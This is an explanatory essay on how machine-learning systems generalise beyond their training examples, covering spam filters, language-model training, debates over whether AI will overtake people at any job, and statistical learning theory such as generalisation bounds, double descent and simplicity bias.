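# Generalisation from Examples in Machine Learning, and Whether It Lets AI Do Tasks It Was Not Programmed For

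## Learning from examples and what counts as a new task

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a person. Its central idea is generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not among the training examples. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants are all built with machine learning, and people use them for many purposes that nobody had in mind while training them. Whether such systems could eventually do any job that a person does depends on what kinds of new case they can handle, and therefore on what counts as new.

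The hope that machines could do tasks they were not programmed for is as old as the field. In 1958 Friedberg, an early researcher on learning machines, argued that for a machine to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either reduce the activity to an exact science and spell it out, or build "a machine that can do things without being told precisely how". The AI researcher François Chollet uses this passage in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to distinguish general learning ability from a collection of separate skills.

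### Rules and weights

Spam filtering is a good example because one programmer tried both hand-written rules and learning from examples. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes spending about six months on hand-written rules. The early ones were easy to write and effective. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (good messages mistaken for spam). The last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules rejected more good mail.

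He then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts the program worked out, for every word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. When new mail comes in, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from an even 0.5 and combines them:

P = (p₁p₂…p₁₅) / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₁₅))

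In Graham's table, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message containing both words, with no other evidence, scored 0.9997. The filter treated anything above 0.9 as spam. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and threw out no good mail. It also used clues that nobody had written into a rule. The web code for bright red, "ff0000", was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic term, while "describe" appeared in none of the 4,000 spams.

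Graham wrote the program, but no line of it mentions red text. How it classifies a message depends on the table of numbers, which came from the mail. Learning programs in general work this way. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) describes a learning program as a set of flexible rules with adjustable parameters, so that changing the parameters changes the program. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Its main parameters are the weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the units in the next layer.

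Counting was enough for Graham because his filter treats each word separately. Training a network has to find weights that work together, which requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. A small filter with one weight per word might add up the weights of the words in a message to get a score s, then turn the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If "click" has the weight 0.5 and "offer" 0.3, a training message with just these two words gets s = 0.8 and p = 0.69. A common loss for probabilities, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the message is labelled "spam", the loss is 0.37, and it would be 0 if p were 1.

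Calculus gives the slope of this loss with respect to either weight as p − 1, or −0.31, so raising the weights a little lowers the loss. Training therefore moves each weight a small step against the slope, say by a tenth of it, to 0.531 and 0.331. The same message now gets p = 0.70 and a loss of 0.35. Had the label been "not spam", both weights would have gone down. Repeating this step over very many examples, usually in small random batches, is called gradient descent. A large network has billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out all the slopes at once, but each step works the same way. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) stresses that the step is also the same wherever the labels come from, and he treats scoring an output and nudging the parameters as the common method behind image recognition, language models and game-playing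 programs.

A low loss on the training mail does not by itself show that a filter will work on new mail. A filter with enough weights could store all 8,000 messages with their labels, classify them all correctly, and be useless on the next one to arrive. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its examples and misses the pattern behind them. Developers guard against it by holding examples back. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) describes dividing the data into three sets. The developer uses only the training data to adjust the weights, and uses the validation data to check during training how the model does on other points. The test data stay unseen until the end and supply the final score.

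The training distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. A message that resembles those examples is in distribution, and one that differs from them in a way that matters for the task is out of distribution. A good test score shows that a model can handle further cases from the training distribution, and Graham's held-out messages came from the same mailbox as his training examples. He got a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so his filter treated the word as strong evidence that a message was legitimate. The word would be no help in filtering a florist's mail. Even in Graham's mailbox, one spam got through because it happened to be full of words like "perl" and "python". Spam also changes over time, as senders respell words to get past filters. Graham's remedy was to let users keep adding the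 spam they deleted to the examples. This works by moving the training distribution towards the new mail, so it doesn't show how well a filter would handle a kind of mail it had never met.

### How a language model is made, and how it gets a task

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, a language model sees a stretch of text and has to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is whichever token came next. Rothschild describes it as one of the more startling discoveries in the field that this sort of prediction, at sufficient scale, yields systems that translate, summarise and hold a conversation.

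Most companies publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of models, the larger of which has about 32 billion parameters. The team pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, and the remaining training took about nine.

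Those nine days went into what developers call post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions with good replies, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable. Ettinger and colleagues next trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training adjusts it towards those that earned a reward. Developers can use this method without writing model answers, as long as they can score the attempts. They use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same broad sequence for general-purpose AI as a whole, with pre-training runs at the leading companies that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

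After training, a user gives the model a task by writing a prompt. The prompt may only describe the task ("say whether this message is spam"), which is zero-shot use, or it may include a few worked examples, which is few-shot use. Picking up a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. Unlike training, which slowly adjusts the model's weights, in-context learning leaves them unchanged.

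Three labelled messages in a prompt are too few to teach a model what spam is, since Graham needed 8,000. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the examples carry information about the task, and the model uses what it learned in pre-training to turn that information into a rule for answering. So the prompt sometimes only selects among things the model could already do. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes between learning a new task from the prompt and recovering one that was present in training. The two look the same to the user, who in both cases enters a few lines of text and gets a correct answer.

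### Three degrees of novelty

The smallest step beyond the training examples is a new instance of the same task. A spam filter, for example, classifies messages it has never seen, but they are of a kind it has seen thousands of times. Chollet calls this ability local generalisation, and his example is a program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labelled ones. Local generalisation requires a dense set of examples from a known range, and machine learning is most dependable when developers have one.

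A task can also be new because it combines trained skills in a way the model has not seen. Suppose a model was trained to sort English mail and, separately, to translate Swahili, but never saw Swahili spam. The relevant ability is called compositional generalisation, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines as systematically recombining previously learned elements to deal correctly with inputs built from them. But the combination is a weak test if the model can translate the message and then sort the translation, because it can apply each skill separately without working out anything new. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) therefore requires that success depend on the elements interacting, though it acknowledges that it can be hard to tell in advance whether a task meets this condition. A Swahili message would meet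 it if the only sign of spam were a phrase that no real bank would use, and that sign were lost in translation.

Then there are tasks unlike any in training. A laboratory builds an instrument on a principle that someone discovered last month, with controls and faults of its own, and asks the model to find out by trial how to keep it running. No text describes the thing. What can carry over is abstract: change one setting at a time, keep a record, distrust a reading that looks too good. Chollet's term is extreme generalisation, the handling of entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier. (Between local and extreme he places broad generalisation, for instance a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. He is grading systems by how wide a family of tasks they cover, so his middle step is not the same thing as recombining skills.)

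### Where one task ends and another begins

A sceptic could fairly object that troubleshooting an unfamiliar machine is already a well-documented skill, so troubleshooting the new instrument is another instance of an old task. This objection has no general answer, because there is no fixed boundary between one task and another.

People who build tests for AI have to decide early what counts as a separate task. James, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *RLBench*, a set of a hundred exercises for a simulated robot arm, that "pick up the apple" and "pick up the banana" could be two tasks or a single task, "pick up the X". They chose to divide each task into variations, such as which object or which colour, and each variation into episodes, which differ in where things lie on the table. When a robot that has practised on apples lifts a banana, the same arm movement counts as a new task if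 each object has its own task, and as a new variation of an old task under their scheme.

Other sources draw the line between tasks differently, and they disagree with one another. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022) treats a change in the question or the set of possible answers as a change of task. By that standard, going from "is this spam?" to "is this urgent?" is a change of task even if the emails are the same. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts reading the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and reading 5 to 9 as different tasks, though most people would call both "reading digits". *Trace* (2026), a collection of visual puzzles, has the strictest definition of the three. Two puzzles are the same task only if they share the same kind of scene, steps that lead to the answer, form of answer and scoring rule. Swapping one colour for another doesn't change the task, but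 "count objects" is much too broad to identify a single task.

The choice of what counts as a new task can make a claim of novelty empty. Suppose a task is "discard every message whose probability of being spam is above t", where t may be any number between 0 and 1. However many values of t appear in training, a value drawn at random afterwards will almost surely be new, so being tested on an unseen task is unimpressive. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about "zero-shot" in general. It adds that, conversely, if the list of possible tasks is finite and fixed, a model could in principle memorise them all, and then it is odd to call any of them unseen.

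*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats training as a sample of tasks, rather than a sample of examples as in the usual theory, and separates new tasks that fall between the trained ones from those that fall outside their range. A task with a new value of t falls between the trained ones. For a model trained on much of the web, though, the edge of that range is hard to find. *OODBench* (2026) argues that, for models that handle images and text together, the boundary between in and out of distribution becomes ill-defined because nobody can list the categories that their training data cover.

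The phrase "not explicitly programmed for" is therefore ambiguous. It usually comes from a definition of machine learning that writers attribute to Arthur Samuel of IBM: the study of how computers can learn "without being explicitly programmed". According to the online biography *Arthur Lee Samuel*, those words are a later paraphrase and do not appear in Samuel's famous paper. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. Samuel supplied the rules of the game and a list of quantities that might matter, and the program worked out how much each one counted. Nobody wrote down the rules for winning, and in that sense every trained model does things it was not explicitly programmed for, as did Graham's filter.

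When people say today that an AI can do a task it was not programmed for, they usually mean something stronger, that nobody trained it for the task. A chatbot that sorts spam on request may fit this description, since no developer trained it specifically to do so. But the web is full of articles about spam and examples of it, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that with training sets this large, we can never be certain that a task was absent. (Researchers call it contamination when the test questions themselves were in the training data.) Chollet adds a stricter requirement, that the situation be new to the developer as well as the system. Otherwise, the developer may have prepared the system for it by choosing the data or building in the right assumptions. He calls success in situations new to both "developer-aware generalization". Evidence of this kind is the hardest to get, but it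 is needed to know what a system will do once its developers have stopped preparing it.

How far a system must generalise to do a job depends on how new the job's tasks are. Where a developer can collect examples of everything a job involves, or can score attempts at it automatically, the system only has to handle new instances of trained tasks, and a machine that is good at nothing else can do the job. Much office work requires more, since each contract or customer complaint mixes familiar elements in a way nobody has quite seen before, but a system that can combine trained skills in new ways could do a lot of it. The claim that machines will overtake people at *any* given job also covers jobs for which nobody has examples, and unprecedented events in ordinary jobs, so it depends on whether systems can do tasks unlike any in their training.

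## The argument that machines will overtake people at any given job

Nobody can learn to run a large company from thousands of graded examples. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, used this job to explain why generalisation matters so much. His report *AGI Safety from First Principles* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. It distinguishes two ways of building AI that can do many things. In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from whatever experience is plentiful and then handles new tasks with little or no training on them. Graham's spam filter is task-based, while a chatbot that sorts mail on request is closer to the generalisation-based approach. The language models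 GPT-2 and GPT-3 were early examples of the generalisation-based approach.

Training an AI directly on the job of chief executive would be very slow. If a developer put an AI in charge of a thousand companies and waited five years to see how each one did, that would yield only a thousand graded attempts. Graham had 8,000 labelled messages for the far simpler task of recognising spam. Ngo concluded that the skill has to come from other tasks with plenty of data, as it does in humans. A new chief executive may never have run a company before, but she has spent decades reading, arguing, planning and judging whom to trust, and most of what she brings to the job comes from that experience.

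In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview by Daniel Filan, Ngo described a general system as one that copes with many environments, picks up a new task from a few demonstrations, and acts coherently over days, weeks or months. He said a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but variety, scarce data and long tasks all require it to "get more out of less". The chief executive's job has all of these features, so AI should overtake people at it late. Ngo expected AI to beat people at many tasks lasting minutes, an hour or perhaps a day before it could do those that take six months or a year, such as starting a company. He expected increasingly general AIs to eventually surpass people at all kinds of tasks, from gathering resources to mathematical research.

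### Moravec's flood

An older version of the argument rests on computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) calculated that a robot vision program would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the work of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching human behaviour overall would take 100 million MIPS. He expected machines of that power to be cheap in the 2020s.

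Moravec argued that computers are universal machines whose potential extends evenly over all tasks, while people are strong mainly at what has long mattered for survival. He pictured a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In this picture, advancing computer performance is water that floods the landscape from the bottom up. In the late 1990s he thought the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century if it kept rising at the same rate.

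This picture doesn't explain where the programs come from. A universal computer can run any program, but a faster chip doesn't come with one for running a company. Moravec was aware of this. He noted that programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made rules when computers were slow and learned from examples once computers were faster, and he expected learning to matter more and more. Ngo's version depends entirely on learning. The rise it describes is in learned ability that carries over from one task to another, and computing power is a reason to expect that rise. Ngo told Filan that once neural networks use as much computation as a human brain, or as all human brains combined, anyone who expects them to stay much less capable needs a specific reason.

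Both versions treat ability as something a machine can have more or less of. Ngo called this a good first approximation and compared it with size. Objects differ in height, weight and width, and no single criterion settles which is bigger, yet it makes sense to talk about machines that are bigger than people. This defence works well when one thing exceeds another in every dimension, but less well for a giraffe and a hippopotamus, because the giraffe is taller and the hippopotamus is usually heavier. If machines are far ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others, an employer can't tell which would do a given job better just from knowing that machines are "more intelligent overall".

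### The premises

The version of the argument below is this report's reconstruction, since neither Moravec nor Ngo sets it out as numbered premises. "General competence" means the part of a system's ability that carries over from task to task.

1. Competence at each job rises with general competence.
2. Machines' general competence rises faster than people's.
3. The rise continues long enough for machines to catch up.
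4. No job depends on something that general competence does not supply.

Therefore machines will eventually be better than people at any given job.

Premise 1 concerns how much of a general improvement carries over to a job, while premise 4 is about things a job requires that no amount of improvement would provide. A system might work out what is wrong with a boiler and still need hands to fix it. A job may also require legal authority to sign a document, or information that only the people in one office have. Some of these gaps are easy to close by adding a robot arm or granting access to the files, but somebody has to do that, however capable the model is.

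### A worked example

Put people at 100 points on some job and let them improve by 2 points a year, because their general competence rises by 2 and all of it reaches the job. Machines start at 40 points, and their general competence rises by 12 points a year. If a share c of that rise carries over to the job, machines score 40 + 12ct after t years and people score 100 + 2t. The scores are equal when

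t = 60 / (12c − 2)

| Share of the rise that carries over (c) | Machines' gain at the job, per year | Change in the gap, per year | Machines catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12 | −10 | after 6 years |
| Half | 6 | −4 | after 15 years |
| A tenth | 1.2 | +0.8 | never |

Machines can catch up only if c is more than one sixth. In the last row, their general competence rises six times as fast as people's, yet they fall further behind at the job every year. Premise 1 is therefore too weak, because it requires only that competence at a job rise with general competence. The rise has to be steep enough that machines improve more at the job each year than people do.

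Progress can also stop too soon. Suppose everything carries over, but machines stop improving after four years, at 88 points. By then people are at 108, so the gap has shrunk from 60 points to 20, and it then grows by 2 points a year. During the first four years, nobody could tell from the scores whether machines would stop at 88 or overtake people two years later. Machines would improve faster than people throughout those four years and still not overtake them.

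Machines can also catch up without any rise in general competence. If developers train a system directly on the job, and it gains 12 points a year there and nothing anywhere else, it again catches up in 6 years. Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him without being good at anything else. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed chess moves like a 3-million-MIPS machine, according to Moravec, while its general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS. The generalisation argument is needed for jobs on which developers can't train a system directly, which is why Ngo's example of the chief executive is a good one.

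The example simplifies a great deal. No real job has a single scale on which a point means the same at the bottom as at the top, and c would differ between parts of the same job. The value of c could also rise as general competence grows, because a system that gets better at learning from a few demonstrations loses less of its ability when it moves to a new task. It could instead fall if the parts of a job that carry over easily from other tasks come first and the remaining parts are peculiar to that job.

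### Many specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that direct training can eventually produce AI systems that together cover every task. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that perform tasks for people, including developing new services. When no existing system can do a job, developers build one that can, increasingly with AI's help. For Drexler, general intelligence is this capacity to develop new capabilities, and it doesn't require a single mind-like agent that does everything.

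So Drexler accepts that machines could outperform people at job after job, but rejects the idea that one general system has to do all those jobs. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) replied that many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing the post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service that understands ideas would pass that impression to a service that writes essays. He also pointed out that people use mostly the same faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to merge them into one system, especially if that system can learn new tasks quickly without its developers having to retrain it.

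Ngo conceded in the same post that he was broadly sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system outdoes people at nearly everything. He suggested that a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. The two men therefore mostly agree about jobs with that much written material.

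They differ over jobs with little data, where a service that develops services must, like any other developer, get the skill from somewhere. Drexler's report recommends pooling experience and gives the example of self-driving vehicles, where data recorded by every car can be used to train one system that they all share. Pooling works well for left turns, which cars make often, but helps much less with mergers between large companies, because there are few of them and each takes years to show whether it succeeded.

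Later developments have made the disagreement less clear. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with many parts of Drexler's report but thought it had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left him with the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. One commenter on Barnett's post went further, saying that AI could have developed into a modular world of services, but that in 2023 there were three big labs with three big models. Barnett replied that human labour is still divided into specialities, even though human assistants are also highly general. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says the spread of systems that combine several models and tools in a structured workflow confirms his view.

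Both can be right about how companies arrange their AI. But if a hundred services run on one foundation model, they share what it learned in pre-training, and a service for a job with few examples works only to the extent that this learning carries over to that job. These services divide the labour but still use the generalisation-based approach, so premise 1 applies to them as much as to a single agent.

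### Whether people are general

The argument so far takes people as proof that a system can learn to do almost anything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player in history, but he is good only compared with other people, who are bad at the game, and he plays far worse than a program that is not particularly hard to write.

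They go on to argue that specialists will outperform generalists among machines as well. A system with limited resources has less for each task when it takes on more of them. Training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse when the tasks compete for its capacity, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold made its great advance in predicting the shapes of proteins with a design and training aimed at that one problem, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it.

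Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right that people can learn only a sliver of all possible tasks, but every job people hold lies within that sliver. The argument about jobs therefore depends only on whether competence carries over between tasks people can learn. Human jobs have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic, physical objects and other people, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They propose that AI should aim for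 a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do. This is the argument's conclusion, reached through fast learning and specialisation instead of one broadly skilled system.

Their view does cast doubt on premise 1. If human ability is a bundle of separate adaptations, a machine might improve enormously at everything people do with text but barely improve at calming a frightened patient, since the second ability evolved separately and may share little with the first. Moravec's peaks are abilities of this kind. But the same view also implies that people are poorly equipped for much modern work. Goldfeder and colleagues name high-dimensional statistics and optimisation under constraints as areas where specialised AI could excel because people are weak at them, and in such jobs a machine needs less skill to overtake people.

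### Skills learned on the job

In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones accepts that neural networks are probably adequate for anything people can do, but he has doubts about training them. A model trained to predict internet text becomes fairly good at many things at once, because the internet covers many things. Doing a job well also takes what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but can't fully write down. Hugh-Jones expects that AI will have to acquire much of it through reinforcement learning on tasks specific to each job, which are scarce and expensive to make.

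He asks whether a good lawyer's tacit skills would help an AI to be a good doctor, or whether those of a town planner in Leeds would help it do the same job in Bristol. People spend years specialising and don't easily move their skills between fields, so he thinks we should probably expect the same of AI. He separates "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which does every job as well as a person. He expects progress to be "a slow grind" in which AI overtakes people in one field after another.

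In the worked example's terms, Hugh-Jones thinks c is small and machines will advance mainly by direct training. That would delay the conclusion without refuting it, at least for jobs on which developers can train machines. The comparison with people also omits a large difference that Moravec pointed out in 1998. Each animal has to learn for itself, but one robot's learning can be copied to another, so every customer's copy starts out fully educated. If training a machine to be a competent town planner costs a fortune, the developer pays it once and can then supply copies to every town hall.

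Copying does not help with knowledge that exists in only one place, such as which Leeds councillor will object to what. A system would have to learn that on the job, as a newcomer does. Copying also does not help where there is nothing to train on. Slowly automating one profession after another requires tasks with results that someone can score, and the chief executive's job offers very few. If Hugh-Jones is right that tacit skill carries over poorly, people could keep jobs like that one long after most others have been automated. His forecast depends heavily on how far reinforcement learning on one set of tasks improves performance on others, which researchers can measure.

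### Being better at a job and replacing the people who do it

The premises do not cover wages or hiring. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to mimic a human mind, but he thought nobody would use them for that, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and people were cheap. He thought human-like machines would not pay for themselves until they were cheaper than people, which meant a price of about $1,000 for the computer that served as the brain. Conversely, an employer may prefer a machine that does somewhat worse work for a hundredth of the price, and Ngo's imitation lawyers only had to be good enough.

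For the most senior jobs, the dispute is about control as well as cost. Drexler argued in his 2019 report that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes an arrangement in which rival AI systems draw up plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems carry out the parts. Ngo thought that efficiency would instead lead organisations to hand over these decisions, because there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out. He added in the interview with Filan that stopping AIs from taking on too much control would have to be a regulatory or governmental choice.

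A machine may outperform every human executive working alone and still do worse than an executive who uses it, for instance because she has information the machine was not given. As long as this is true, an owner who wants the best results has a reason to employ both. That reason disappears once her changes to the machine's plans make them worse on average, which could happen years after the machine first overtook her.

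### Which evidence bears on which premise

Most of the evidence about generalisation concerns premise 1, that competence at each job rises with general competence. Mathematical theory can show when learning carries over to new cases at all. Controlled experiments, including those on reinforcement learning, measure how much carries over between particular tasks, and tests built from unfamiliar tasks measure this where a system has the least relevant prior learning. Statistical studies of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) examine whether there is one general competence, as premises 1 and 2 assume, or several abilities that only partly rise together. Comparisons between specialised and general systems show where training directly for a job still gives better results, as Drexler and Goldfeder and colleagues expect it to.

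Measurements of progress over time bear on premise 2, that machines' general competence is rising faster than people's. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, that the rise will last long enough, because a trend that is about to level off can look like one that isn't. The best evidence for premise 4 comes from putting AI into real jobs, including letting agents run businesses, since a job may depend on things nobody thought to include in a test.

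## Mathematical theory of why trained networks generalise

Statistical learning theory studies when success on examples guarantees success on new cases. Its simplest case is a spam rule written before looking at any mail. If the rule is tested on n messages picked at random from a mailbox, its error rate on them will probably be close to its true error, the share of all mail from that source that it would get wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the observed one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 messages, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error is no more than about 1.2 percentage points above the observed one. This is why developers can trust a score on held-out test data.

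The same reasoning fails for the training data, because training picks whichever rule did best on them, and among enough useless rules one will do well by luck. The remedy is to add up the chances of a lucky result over all the candidates. If H is the set of candidate rules and |H| is their number, the chance that any of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Call that chance δ and solve for ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

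true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.0036, whose square root is 0.06. So, with 95% confidence, a rule that gets 2% of its training examples wrong will get at most about 8% of new cases wrong. The margin would be 1.2 percentage points for a single rule fixed in advance. Choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) rules widens it only to 6 points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

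The guarantee holds for any distribution of cases, as long as the training examples and the new cases are all drawn independently from it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. It limits the guarantee to in-distribution cases.

A small neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless, and theorists call such a bound vacuous. Getting the margin back down to 6 points would take about 3 billion examples.

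### Networks that can memorise noise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether counting a network's weights overstates the range of rules it can learn in practice. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a class picked at random, which removed any real pattern linking images to labels. A version of the Inception image network with 1.65 million weights still fitted all the training images perfectly, and training took only a little longer than usual. It scored 9.78% on test images, about as well as guessing. When trained the same way on the true labels, it also fitted every training image, but scored 85.75% on the test images.

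A network that could learn only a modest set of rules would have failed to fit the random labels, so such a limit can't explain why the network generalised. Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, can't be the main explanation either, because Zhang and colleagues had switched these techniques off in both runs. Switching them on raised the test score on true labels only to about 89%. The two runs differed only in their labels, so nothing they shared, such as the number of weights or the training method, can explain by itself why one network scored 86% and the other 10%.

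Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all the training labels, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had learned whatever pattern remained while memorising the false labels.

### Double descent

Statisticians used to expect a model that fits its training data perfectly to predict badly. In the textbook account, error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as the model gets more parameters. It falls while the model is picking up real patterns and rises once the model has enough parameters to fit noise too. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended this curve to larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), and called the result double descent. The error peaks roughly where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, then falls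 again, sometimes below the lowest point of the U.

Near the peak, hardly any parameter settings fit all the examples, so training ends at one of those few, even if the model's predictions swing wildly between the examples. A larger model can fit the examples in many ways. According to Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the settings that give simple solutions take up more of the available space as the model grows, and training becomes more likely to end at one.

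Double descent is well known but has limited relevance to chatbots. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size, possibly because stopping training early removes the effect. Language models also tend to have plenty of training data for their size. The Olmo 3 models were trained on more than a hundred tokens per parameter, whereas Zhang's networks had about thirty weights per image.

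### The preference for simple solutions

Wilson's explanation depends on training ending at simple solutions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether simplicity matters, using a system small enough to count every possibility. Their networks took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit all the training examples and differ only on the test. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance, since on any unseen input half of them output 0 and half output 1.

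They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers. A function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses to almost nothing. The list for a typical function hardly compresses.

Before training, when its weights are random, a network is far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. With a narrow range, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, which offset the doubling in the number of functions. After training, these networks predicted simple targets well. Networks with the widest range also fitted the training examples perfectly but did much worse on the test. Their simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one,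 but this was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity causes generalisation, because when the researchers changed the preference, the test error changed too. When the target was very complex, the preference did not help and all the networks did badly. Whether it helps in practice depends on whether real tasks have simple patterns. The preference also appears outside toy systems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that GPT-3 favours simple number sequences, and that its larger versions do so more strongly.

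### Bounds that depend on compression

The classical bound treats all candidate rules alike. A better bound gives each rule h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1, and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights of 1/|H| give the classical bound. Unequal weights give a smaller margin for the favoured rules and a larger one for the rest. A natural choice is to halve the weight for every bit it takes to store the rule. For a trained network that compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then only about C × ln 2, however many parameters the network has.

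If the network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 examples, could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the margin would drop from 1,490 percentage points to 26. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from a single model to a spread of similar models around it.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained useful bounds in this way for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of examples. Wilson cites a later compression bound for a CIFAR-10 network, also with millions of weights, which caps its error at 16.6% with at least 95% confidence. For comparison, the Inception networks of Zhang and colleagues misclassified between 11% and 14% of the test images. Compression bounds also distinguish real labels from random ones, which the older theory could not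 do. A network that has memorised random labels must store them, so it compresses badly and its bound is vacuous.

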